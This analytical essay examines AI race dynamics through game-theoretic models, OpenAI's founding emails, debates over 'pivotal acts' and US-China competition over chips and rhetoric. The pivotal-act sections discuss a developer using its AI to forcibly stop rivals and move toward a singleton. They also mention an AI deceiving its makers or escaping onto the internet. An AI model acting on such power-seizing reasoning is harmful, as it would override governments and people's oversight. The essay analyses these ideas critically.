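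Wanting a singleton affects this ranking. A government that only fears living under someone else's singleton can be content if nobody builds one. But one that wants to build its own, because it expects to end war or secure its values for good, has a reason to race even if its rival holds back. If such a government values victory three times as highly as the government with k = 9, its k falls to 3, and it will prefer mutual restraint only when the chance of losing control is above 25 per cent, rather than 10 per cent. A rival that cannot tell the two kinds of government apart has less reason to trust either.

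## Developers who seek to win so that a worse one does not

Some developers want to win the race because they expect somebody to build superintelligence anyway and think a rival would be less careful. Tan adds this motive to his model of two states racing to deploy AGI. In his basic model, the size of a shared disaster has no effect on whether a state would rather lead than follow. But once a state believes it is the safer of the two, it has more reason to hurry the worse the disaster would be.

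### The saviour premium

Let π_self be the chance of success that a state gives its own AGI, and π_rival the chance it gives its rival's. If the winner takes everything, leading is better than following by

$$\pi_{\text{self}}V-I+D(\pi_{\text{self}}-\pi_{\text{rival}}),$$

where V, I and D are the prize, the cost of deploying and the cost of a disaster, as before. Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It measures how much expected harm the state thinks it prevents by deploying its own system in place of its rival's. The state wants to go first once V exceeds

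$$\frac{I-D(\pi_{\text{self}}-\pi_{\text{rival}})}{\pi_{\text{self}}}.$$

If I = 1 and D = 10, a state that gives both systems a 0.6 chance of working has a threshold of 1.67, as in the basic model. If it gives its rival's system only a 0.5 chance, the premium is 10 × 0.1 = 1. That covers the whole cost of deploying, so the threshold falls to zero and the state would go first for almost any prize. If D were 100, a difference of one percentage point would have the same effect.

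The people who fear a catastrophe most may therefore race hardest, provided they trust themselves more than their rivals. Two states can each trust themselves more than the other. If each gives itself a 0.6 chance of avoiding catastrophe and the other 0.5, at least one of them is wrong, but both want to go first. Suppose the true chance is 0.5 for both and the prize is worth almost nothing. The state that deploys then has an expected payoff of −6 and the other has −5, whereas both would have had zero if neither had deployed.

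The belief can also be true. Tan expects states that invest different amounts in safety research to end up with systems that differ in safety. But in his model safety improves with time spent on research, so a state has to compare the two systems as they would be on the day each was deployed. A state whose system would reach a safety level of 0.6 after twelve months would be at 0.5 after about nine. If it deploys more than about three months early to beat a rival that would have reached 0.5, it loses the safety advantage that justified going first.

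The premium also assumes that the rival will go ahead. If the rival will deploy only with probability r when the state waits, a worse disaster favours going first only if

$$r>\frac{1-\pi_{\text{self}}}{1-\pi_{\text{rival}}},$$

which is 0.8 in the example. A state that thinks its rival is 70 per cent likely to deploy should become more cautious as D grows, even if it is sure that it would do a better job. A state that thinks its own system has half the risk of its rival's needs to be only 50 per cent sure. So fear speeds up the race only among developers who think both that they are safer and that someone else is likely enough to build the technology if they don't.

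### The most confident developer decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a related problem. Several people can each take a step that would affect everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each judges independently whether the step would do more good than harm. If it would do more harm than good, it will still happen if just one person overestimates its value enough to act. This becomes more likely as the number of people who could act grows.

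Suppose the step has a true value of −1, and each person goes ahead if their own estimate of it is positive. If each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, one person would wrongly go ahead 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four people and 82 per cent with ten. This happens even if nobody is selfish and the estimates are right on average, because the step is taken whenever the highest estimate is positive.

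Tan's formula differs from this curse, although he presents it as a version of it. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, the value of the step doesn't depend on who takes it, and once someone has acted the others have nothing left to do. The saviour premium depends entirely on who acts, and each new developer may give the others another rival to worry about. Both problems still select for overconfidence. Suppose five groups are thinking of starting AI labs that would all be equally safe, and each misjudges its own advantage by a random amount. There is a 58 per cent chance that at least one overrates itself by more than a standard deviation, and that group has the strongest reason to start a lab. A founder's sincere confidence is therefore weaker evidence of a real advantage than it would be if founders were chosen at random.

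In one of the paper's historical cases, the physicist Joseph Rotblat reasoned much as the saviour does. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he changed his mind because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off the British atomic project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the likelihood that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

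Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone. They can pool their information, or each can account for the fact that their decision matters only when everyone else has decided against acting. In one example, the step is as likely to be good as bad, and people's estimates are as uncertain as its true value. A person deciding alone should then act on any estimate above zero, but each of two people should require an estimate above 0.54, and each of four about 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* likewise argues that the curse does not afflict all agents as such. But the correction requires founders to doubt their own judgement, and the most confident are the least likely to do so.

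*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* criticizes the recommendation, pointing out that the paper proposing it admits the historical record does not clearly support it. The same logic applies to people who can block something good. If a pause in AI development needed every leading developer to join, one developer that mistakenly thought the pause harmful could prevent it.

### Why OpenAI's founders entered the race

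Before OpenAI existed, its founders were already arguing that they should build AI before a worse developer did. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI's own publications. In May 2015, Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost definitely no. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", structured as a nonprofit so that the technology would belong to the world. His email expresses the two beliefs that turn fear of AI into a reason to hurry: that someone will build it regardless, and that the most likely builder is worse.

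By early 2016, fear of DeepMind's intentions was making competition in AI more expensive. DeepMind, owned by Google, was the leading AI lab of the time. In February 2016, Musk told OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman to offer recruits more money. In the same email, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". This is a competitor's description, not evidence of what DeepMind wanted. The bidding had begun on the day OpenAI launched, when Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to his whole team and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A few weeks before the launch, Musk had wanted to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, to avoid sounding hopeless beside Google and Facebook.

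The founders soon had the same fear about each other. OpenAI (2024) published emails from the autumn of 2017, when the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, told Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his worry that DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, might create one, but they thought the structure Musk wanted could give him absolute control. Musk had written that he would control the company at first, but that this would change quickly and he would end up with about a quarter of the influence on a large board. He broke off the talks within minutes of their email and left OpenAI's board the following February.

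In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever also admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* treats the messages mainly as a record of a power struggle that ended with Altman as chief executive. Ambition and fear of a dictatorship are hard to separate here, since someone who distrusts everybody else with AGI will want to be in charge of it.

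The fear also pushed OpenAI to behave like an ordinary contender. In July 2017, Sutskever listed what the company needed to build safe AGI, including the best results every year and "an overwhelming hardware advantage". In January 2018, Brockman proposed a "better red than dead" outlook, meaning that OpenAI should lose a close race rather than destroy the world. But he also wanted a very large data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020. In December 2018, Musk wrote that OpenAI had no chance of staying relevant beside Google without a dramatic change, and that it needed billions of dollars a year. Three months later, OpenAI announced a company that could take investors' money in return for a capped profit.

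### The companies that followed

Former OpenAI employees, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic has described its strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. Tan cites Dario Amodei's argument that being at the frontier gives the company leverage over the industry's safety standards. Musk started xAI in 2023 and, in Tan's account, presented its "maximum truth-seeking AI" as a correction to the systems of OpenAI and Google.

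Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to make only one product, a safe superintelligence. In its founding announcement, the company promised to protect safety work from short-term commercial pressure and to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. It did not argue there that it had to beat a particular rival, so it fits the pattern less closely. But it too offered a safer route to superintelligence by adding another developer trying to build it.

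The private emails are better evidence of motive than these public statements, because OpenAI's founders wrote them before they had anything to sell and without expecting the world to read them. They are still not neutral. Altman was trying to recruit a rich donor known to fear AI, so he had reason to emphasize the danger. OpenAI chose which emails to publish while Musk was suing it, and presented them to show that Musk had wanted control. The emails establish that fear of a particular rival was among the founders' reasons, but they can't show how much it mattered compared with money, scientific ambition or the wish to be in charge.

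The emails also cannot show what would have happened if OpenAI had never existed. Sutskever estimated in 2017 that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000 of the chips used to train AI, while OpenAI had 600. Google would probably have built powerful AI eventually, but that is not enough to support the founders' argument, because their entry could still have made Google go faster. Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which suggests that it did. A newcomer might make up for the added haste by being much safer or by getting its rivals to copy its precautions, but these benefits would have to be large if adding a lab is as dangerous as it is in Gan's model.

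Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's shift away from its original form went to trial in 2026. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reported that May that the jury had rejected his $150 billion claim. The verdict settled little about the race, because the jurors did not have to decide whether the founders had been right to fear Google or whether their entry had made anybody safer. The emails disclosed in the case are more useful than the verdict for answering those questions.

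By 2026, people were applying the same argument to countries. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), American labs and policymakers feared that slowing down alone would give China the lead. Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, suggests principles that limit the harm if a developer turns out to be wrong, and that help distinguish a justified race from "hubristic self-delusion". A developer could apply this to the saviour premium by announcing in advance what would show that its rival was no longer close, or that its own system was no safer than its rival's, and promising to slow down if either proved true.

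### Plans to stop everyone else

A careful developer that wins the race has not removed the danger if a careless one can finish a year later. Some people in AI safety have concluded that the winner should therefore carry out a "pivotal act", a single action, taken with its AI, that permanently stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. The usual example is destroying the world's AI chips, which proponents offer to illustrate the power required, not as a real plan. Destroying the chips once would not be enough, because governments would treat the developer as an enemy and rebuild the factories. To make the ban last, the developer would need continuing power over every state that might try again, which would take it a long way towards being a singleton.

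The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) argues in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that plans to shut down rivals by force do harm long before anyone can carry them out. His definition of force includes hacking into rivals' systems, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, running mass propaganda campaigns against them, and threatening to do any of these.

A company with this plan has to hire people who will accept a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and they will find it hard to cooperate honestly with other institutions. As the company grows, they will also begin to distrust new colleagues who question the plan. Rival companies will find out about the plan as people change jobs. Their staff may fear for their own safety, since an attack on their hardware could go wrong and injure them. They will also see that losing the race means losing any say over the future and any chance to try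 their own ideas about safety, so they will take more risks to avoid losing. If the first company does get a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it before anybody can stop them or put up a defence. A rushed pivotal act might itself cause the catastrophe, especially if the AI had been deceiving its makers.

Critch accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he denies that the first developer must therefore stop them itself. It could demonstrate its systems' abilities to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger, and they could help bring in regulation. He thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as an AI escaping onto the internet, but he doesn't want AI companies to do the planning. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and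 pivotal processes*, he proposes reaching safety through many smaller steps by many people and institutions. He concedes that this takes more coordination, but expects the risks to be less extreme.

Many who replied to Critch doubted that regulation would work. One reader objected that calling the problem the United Nations' job does no good if nobody can persuade the United Nations to care. Others pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. There is no worldwide ban on this research, although most people understand plagues and no giant industry backs it. The critics argued that if governments couldn't ban it, they were unlikely to regulate AI successfully. In their view, a plan to act alone might cause all the harm Critch describes and still be much more likely to prevent extinction than waiting for an agreement.

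This reply does not refute most of Critch's account of the harm. Whether it succeeds depends on how the chance that a company could safely overpower every government compares with the chance that governments could agree. Neither side has made this comparison in detail. To overpower every government safely, a company would need an extremely powerful and very well controlled AI. If developers knew how to control such an AI, governments might also find it easier to agree, because they would have a safe way to get its benefits.

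Another reply is that well-meaning teams have no reason to race one another, since a good team should be equally happy for any other good team to carry out a pivotal act. If the other contenders are bad, a good team has to race in any case. A norm that good people should take the opportunity if they get it would therefore make no difference to the race, since bad people would ignore it.

OpenAI's emails are evidence against this. Its founders said they wanted AGI to benefit everyone, yet within two years they did not trust one another with control of it. Teams with the same values may also disagree about whose system is safe, and that disagreement is enough to produce Tan's saviour premium. Musk's remarks about DeepMind also give some support to Critch's claim that a supposed intention is enough to cause haste. DeepMind had not tried to rule the world, but Musk raised OpenAI's salaries because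 he believed it might.

### When the winner can stop the others

*Claim*, a short forum note by Yefreitor, uses a simple game to show how a credible pivotal act could encourage a race. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to accelerate. A developer that accelerates has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, which is worth −1 to both. If neither accelerates, both get zero. A developer gets u₁ for building the first safe AI and a smaller payoff, u₂, if the other builds it.

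In one version, whoever finishes first immediately takes control of all other AI development. Even if both developers accelerate, only one system could cause a catastrophe, so the overall risk is p. In the other, the winner can't stop the loser, so both systems get built and the risk rises to 1 − (1 − p)². The table gives one developer's expected payoffs when u₁ = 1, u₂ = 0 and p = 0.6.

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates, and the winner stops the loser | Rival accelerates, and nobody can stop the loser |
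|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Accelerate | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.76 |

In this example, a developer has reason to race only if the winner could use a pivotal act to stop the loser. In that case, a developer that expects its rival to accelerate does better to accelerate too. Otherwise, holding back is better whatever the rival does, because a second dangerous system adds more risk than the chance of winning is worth.

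In general, mutual restraint is stable in both versions if p is above u₁/(1 + u₁). A mutual race is always stable when the winner can stop the loser. When it can't, a mutual race is stable only if

$$p<\frac{u_1-u_2}{u_1+u_2+2}.$$

The note's payoffs and these conditions are correct, but Yefreitor is wrong to conclude that, when the winner can stop the loser, mutual restraint could never survive a small chance that one side accelerates by mistake. It can whenever p is above the first threshold, because a developer that is nearly sure its rival will hold back then does worse by accelerating. In the example, each developer should hold back if it is at least 50 per cent sure that the other will.

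At lower levels of danger, the game also supports the case for pivotal acts. If p is 0.2, both developers accelerate whether or not the winner can stop the loser, but the risk is 20 per cent if it can and 36 per cent if it can't. With u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0, a pivotal act lowers the risk when p is below one third and doesn't change it when p is between one third and one half. Above one half, it makes a race possible between developers who don't trust each other. The effect of a pivotal act also depends on how bad it is to lose. If u₂ is −0.8, so that a rival's success is nearly as bad as a catastrophe, a race can persist without a pivotal act until p reaches 0.82.

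Yefreitor assumes that a pivotal act always works and that planning one changes nothing else. Critch argues that the plan itself changes how rivals behave. One could model this by raising p when developers fear each other, or by lowering u₂, since a developer that expects its rival to attack has more to lose. If p starts at 0.2, a pivotal act would stop being an improvement if the fear it caused raised p above 0.36.

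### Whether talk of total war creates one

The economist Robin Hanson had raised a broader form of Critch's worry in a 2008 blog post, *Total Tech Wars*. Any major technology makes some people richer than others, so anyone can describe it as a contest, and can then describe the contest as a total war, in which the other side will accept only complete victory and cooperating with it is foolish. Hanson argued that such a war begins as soon as a substantial group believes in it, because the others then have to treat it as one too. He was writing mainly about computer emulations of human brains, which he expected to cause enormous disruption, but he saw nothing in the technology that made total war necessary. He hoped that firms would seek ordinary profits and come to depend on one another, and he warned against careless talk that others might reasonably take as a sign of hostile plans.

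Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was working on how to make a superintelligent AI friendly to humans, replied that he would never have used such an inflammatory phrase. He preferred "winner take all", which does not imply violence. He argued that the technology itself would create this situation, regardless of how people described it or whether anyone made a mistake, and that escaping it would take a special effort that might fail. An unfriendly AI with a decisive lead, he thought, would gain far more by taking over than by trading. He added that he had tried to reduce conflict between well-meaning projects by proposing a goal they could share. The AI would work out what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, instead of imposing its makers' politics.

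Hanson answered that a winner-take-all contest is a total war for the losers, whether the winner shoots them or lets them starve. If beliefs alone can make any technology winner-take-all, then someone who says that AI is unusually so needs an argument that doesn't rest on what people believe. Yudkowsky argued that an AI could improve itself quickly enough to leave everybody else behind, but Hanson was not convinced.

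Yudkowsky and Hanson could both be partly right. If Yudkowsky is right about the technology, the winner would gain just as much whether or not people talk about it. But contenders have to act on their beliefs long before they know whether he is right. Among companies, those beliefs have not so far led to the total war that Hanson feared. OpenAI's founders thought that a victory for Google might lead to a dictatorship, yet at the end of 2018 they were still buying computing from Google.

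## American talk of winning and China's response

Hanson's warning about careless talk applies to governments as well as companies. American officials and company heads often speak of winning an AI race against China, and some of them mean a lead that nobody could reverse. A Chinese leader who believed them would have a strong reason to race. But so far, little in the public record suggests that the Chinese government is trying to build superintelligence first. American limits on chip sales to China have probably provoked it more than American speeches have.

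*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) treated the rhetoric of an AI race as a risk in its own right. It considered the effects of both race rhetoric and an actual race, including cut corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. A 2019 essay from the think tank CNAS went further, arguing that the real danger for each country was the perception of a race, which would make everyone rush to deploy unsafe systems, rather than falling behind.

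American talk of winning can lead China to race only in some kinds of competition. In a prisoner's dilemma, China would accelerate whatever the United States said. In a trust game, a public vow to win could lead China to race, but only if it reduced China's confidence in American restraint below the level needed for a pause. That level was as low as 20 per cent in one of Roussel and colleagues' examples.

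### What Americans say they want to win

The clearest American statements about a permanent lead came from people in the industry. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival was at stake. Later that year, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in which allied countries would build up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by the journalist Yi-Ling Liu in Transformer, describes the choice this would leave authoritarian countries: become liberal democracies in return for AI's economic benefits, or face a superior military equipped with AI. This is the closest of the American proposals to a plan for a singleton, although a coalition would run it.

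The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report on 19 November 2024. According to MeriTalk, the first of the report's 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted the United States to get AGI first, which is a different goal from permanently keeping others from getting it. The original Manhattan Project, for example, made the United States the first country with nuclear weapons, but its monopoly lasted four years.

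Most American talk about beating China is more ordinary. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples from both parties. In his farewell address in January 2025, President Biden said that America, not China, must lead the world in developing AI. At a Senate hearing that May, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China, the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", and Altman asked for sensible regulation "that does not slow us down". Politicians say similar things about steel and electric cars, and people don't take them to mean that the winner will control the world.

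The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is harder to classify. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* describes a race for "global dominance", but the White House page *AI Action Plan* says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and security benefits. This is the kind of advantage a market leader has and can lose. Trump went further in the preamble, quoted in Computer Weekly (2025), and called for the United States to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". That wording suggests a permanent lead, even if the government means to secure it with exports and data centres.

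The statements of 2026 are no more precise. In August, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Besides his slogan about whoever wins AI, Trump insisted that the United States was leading China and everyone else "and will continue to do so", as Rendall and colleagues report. Neither explained what the winner would do after winning.

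### Words and beliefs

According to Liu, the belief spread among American policymakers under Biden that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever got it first a decisive strategic advantage. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, by the China analyst Paul Triolo in the Cairo Review, describes how a general worry about misuse of AI in 2021 and 2022 turned into a worry that China would reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages". In October 2022, the administration imposed sweeping controls on exports of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Liu reports that fears about AGI were part of the reason.

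Trump's officials talk more about dominance, but several of them doubt that AGI is near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then in charge of the administration's AI policy, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The administration has also allowed Nvidia, under certain conditions, to ship China its H200 chips, which are useful for training advanced AI. It would be unlikely to help China catch up if it thought the next few years would decide who ruled the world.

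Chinese leaders can't see what American officials privately believe. They may believe the boasts about winning, or judge the United States by its actions, which have been mixed. If they believe the boasts, a slogan about market share could alarm them as much as a real plan for a singleton.

### What China has planned and spent

China declared its ambition to lead in AI before American officials began to warn of an AI race with it. In July 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In the slides *AGI*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) quoted the plan's aim of building "China's first-mover advantage". CNAS (2018) gave the plan's target for the industry as $150 billion by 2030. According to Liu, American fears of losing a race to China started with this plan, so the first provocation, if it was one, came from China. But a first-mover advantage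 in a $150 billion industry is much less than control over every other state.

Later Chinese plans focus on using AI throughout the economy. The AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive of them, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Trump's call for unchallenged dominance, the boldest official American statement, came a month before the State Council issued the initiative's main guidelines in August 2025, but the guidelines contain no comparable statement. The National Development and Reform Commission, which runs economic planning, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

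China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This is a small change from AI+. "Explore" commits the government to very little, but firmer wording in the future could be a sign that China is responding to American talk of winning.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, found that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. The country's top leaders had not made it a national priority, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They also point to work on a national AI law, an AI safety association that Chinese experts launched in February 2025 with government support, and Premier Li Qiang's global AI governance plan, announced that July. The safety work is weaker evidence that China is not racing than the absence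 of a Manhattan Project, because a country can take safety seriously and still want to win. The Biden administration set up a safety institute while it was trying to keep China behind.

China also appears to be investing less in AI than the United States. Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers, raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock market flotation, while Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. The largest sum announced in China is a trillion yuan, roughly $140 billion. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) calls this a government investment, but its source is an announcement by Bank of China, a state-owned bank, and the money is for AI and robotics in general. The Chinese government has also made no concerted effort to centralise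 control of the country's computing power, which Liu considers necessary for any serious state project to build AGI by scaling up today's methods.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a company conference that AGI was only a beginning and the ultimate goal was superintelligence. American observers noticed, and Rendall and colleagues cite, among other reports, an NBC News article from that October about China starting to talk about superintelligence. But Alibaba sells cloud computing, so Wu has the same commercial reasons as an American chief executive to promise a lot.

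### Whether Americans invented the race

Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, argues that the race for superintelligence between the United States and China is largely an American story. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Amadori and colleagues quote at length, he points out that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. The stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West and don't match how China describes its own AI development. He thinks there is a race to AGI, but mostly among American companies.

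In April 2026, he, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim completed a paper, *When the Chips Are Down*, about how the technology industry has used the story. Liu's article draws on it for examples:

- In 2017, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch.
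- In 2018, Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones.
- In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a Californian bill to require safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the Action Plan and invoked it in every policy proposal, including looser copyright rules.

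The examples show that companies gain from the story, but the story could still be true. Companies also disagree about export controls. Anthropic has called for tighter controls to keep China behind, while Nvidia, which wants to sell its chips, has called the controls misguided. What companies want therefore can't settle whether China is racing. China's own record is better evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view.

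Rendall and colleagues agree with him about the present. As of October 2026, they saw no public sign, in China's words or actions, that it was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also saw less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story of an arms race takes hold. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports a similar warning from a collection of essays published at Cambridge in June 2026. Its contributors worry less about whether the story is accurate than that it could become self-fulfilling.

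Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said that its opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If many Chinese officials reacted the same way, American talk could weaken the opponents of a race before the government had decided to join one. But this is one remark about the debate inside China, and it doesn't show that China changed what it did.

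Race talk has also made cooperation harder in the United States. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with two Chinese scientists in spring 2026 to call for cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. A week later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the American and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading for the United States. Officials who use this language may therefore still be willing to negotiate.

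### The case that China would race anyway

Some writers treat the race between the two countries as real. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and sees little sign of an arms-control agreement. The political scientist Graham Allison, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, expects AI to be at the forefront of "the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen", meaning a contest between a rising power and the one it threatens to displace.

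If they are right, Chinese leaders don't need American speeches to know that AI matters. They can see the data centres, and any state in their position would want to avoid depending on a rival for a technology that might decide wars. Nuclear history supports this. The United States said nothing in public about its atomic bomb until it had used one, and the Soviet Union began its own programme anyway. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov was alarmed to notice that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and he urged Stalin to build a bomb.

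Secrecy is another reason to be cautious about the Chinese record. Reuters reported in 2025 that the Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal confidential information. A state that was racing might publish modest plans about factories and hospitals while secretly funding something larger, and its public documents would then look much as China's do now. A project on the American scale would be hard to hide because it would need enormous numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, but a smaller one that prepared for a later sprint would be easier.

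Chinese developers might also be holding back only because they lack chips. In a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been his company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. Kwan Yee Ng of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI makes the related point that, with fewer chips and less capital, it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on ever larger models. On this view, China plans to spread AI through industry because it lacks the resources to race for larger models, and it might change that plan as soon as it had them.

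However, several prominent Chinese scientists doubt on scientific grounds that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs an AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think a true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Chinese companies have also released many of their best models for anyone to download, which a company seeking a monopoly would be unlikely to do. But a company that is behind has a reason to give models away, because this reduces what the leader can charge. Its openness now is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it were ahead.

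### Provocation by chip controls

American actions may have provoked China more than American words. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which harsher American measures lead a cornered China to look for ways to pressure the United States, which then has more reason to be harsh. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Biden's chip restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

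The controls are also the best evidence that the hope of a permanent lead has affected China at all. Some of the officials who designed them believed that whoever reached AGI first would dominate for good, and China has since made it a priority to end its dependence on foreign technology. But better domestic chips would be useful to China with or without a race to superintelligence. The controls have also slowed China down. According to the statement that Gorman quoted, Chinese developers without the best chips must use twice the power for the same results. The controls may have made China both more determined and less capable, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

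### How to tell provocation from ambition

If China started racing, people who blamed Washington and people who blamed Beijing would both say they had predicted it. The table lists evidence that would help decide between the two explanations.

| Evidence | If the United States provoked China | If China was acting on its own ambition |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | New money for AGI soon after American declarations or controls | Money already promised earlier, or following technical successes |
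| Internal documents | Officials give American aims as the reason | Officials give growth, prestige or military needs as the reason |
| A softer American line | China slows down or accepts inspection | China carries on as before |

Timing is the easiest of these to check, but it is also the easiest to misread because both governments respond to the same technical news. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its R1 model on the same day that Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. A rise in Chinese spending that year could be a response to Trump, DeepSeek's success, or both. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that the Chinese government redoubled its efforts to spread AI through the economy after Chinese models matched Western ones, which suggests that success at home was part of the reason.

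The sale of H200 chips could help show whether China is unwilling to race or merely unable. If its government takes most of the new chips for one large training project, the chip shortage had probably been holding it back. If the chips go to hospitals, factories and dozens of competing companies, the government probably means what it says in its official plans. The test would be imperfect because the conditions on the sales may limit who can buy the chips and how many.

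Internal documents would be the best evidence, but historians may have to wait decades for them. The United States could get an answer sooner if it softened its line and offered a specific limit that both sides could verify. If China refused a fair offer, that would count against the view that American talk is the main obstacle. Amadori and colleagues warn that officials who think of AI as an ordinary technology may see no need for such an agreement until superintelligence looks close, and by then the two countries may have too little time or goodwill left to make one.

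## Sabotage and preventive attack against the leader

A state that is losing the race can speed up, or it can try to stop the leader with spies, hackers or missiles. In political science, a preventive attack is the use of force or sabotage now to keep a rival from growing stronger later. Whether a bid for a singleton would provoke one depends largely on what the losing state expects to happen if it waits. Some writers hope the threat of attack would deter anyone from making the bid.

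### Why a rival may not dare to wait

In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma, in which what one state does to be safer makes others less safe. The others arm in response, and everyone can end up in more danger even though nobody wanted a war. The dilemma is mild when defending is easier than attacking and states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A border fortress, for instance, doesn't threaten the neighbouring state. The dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and weapons look the same whatever their owner intends.

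A race for superintelligence may come close to the worst case for preventive attack. A data centre that designs medicines looks much like one that searches for ways to disarm a rival. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), think that inspectors would need access to a state's military and economic secrets to tell civilian AI from military AI. And if the first to finish gets permanent control, moving first is worth more than any defence. Unlike a state that falls behind in missiles, which can build more the next year, a state that falls behind in a race for a singleton may never get another chance to respond, so it has to act while it is still unsure whether the leader's project will work and what the leader wants.

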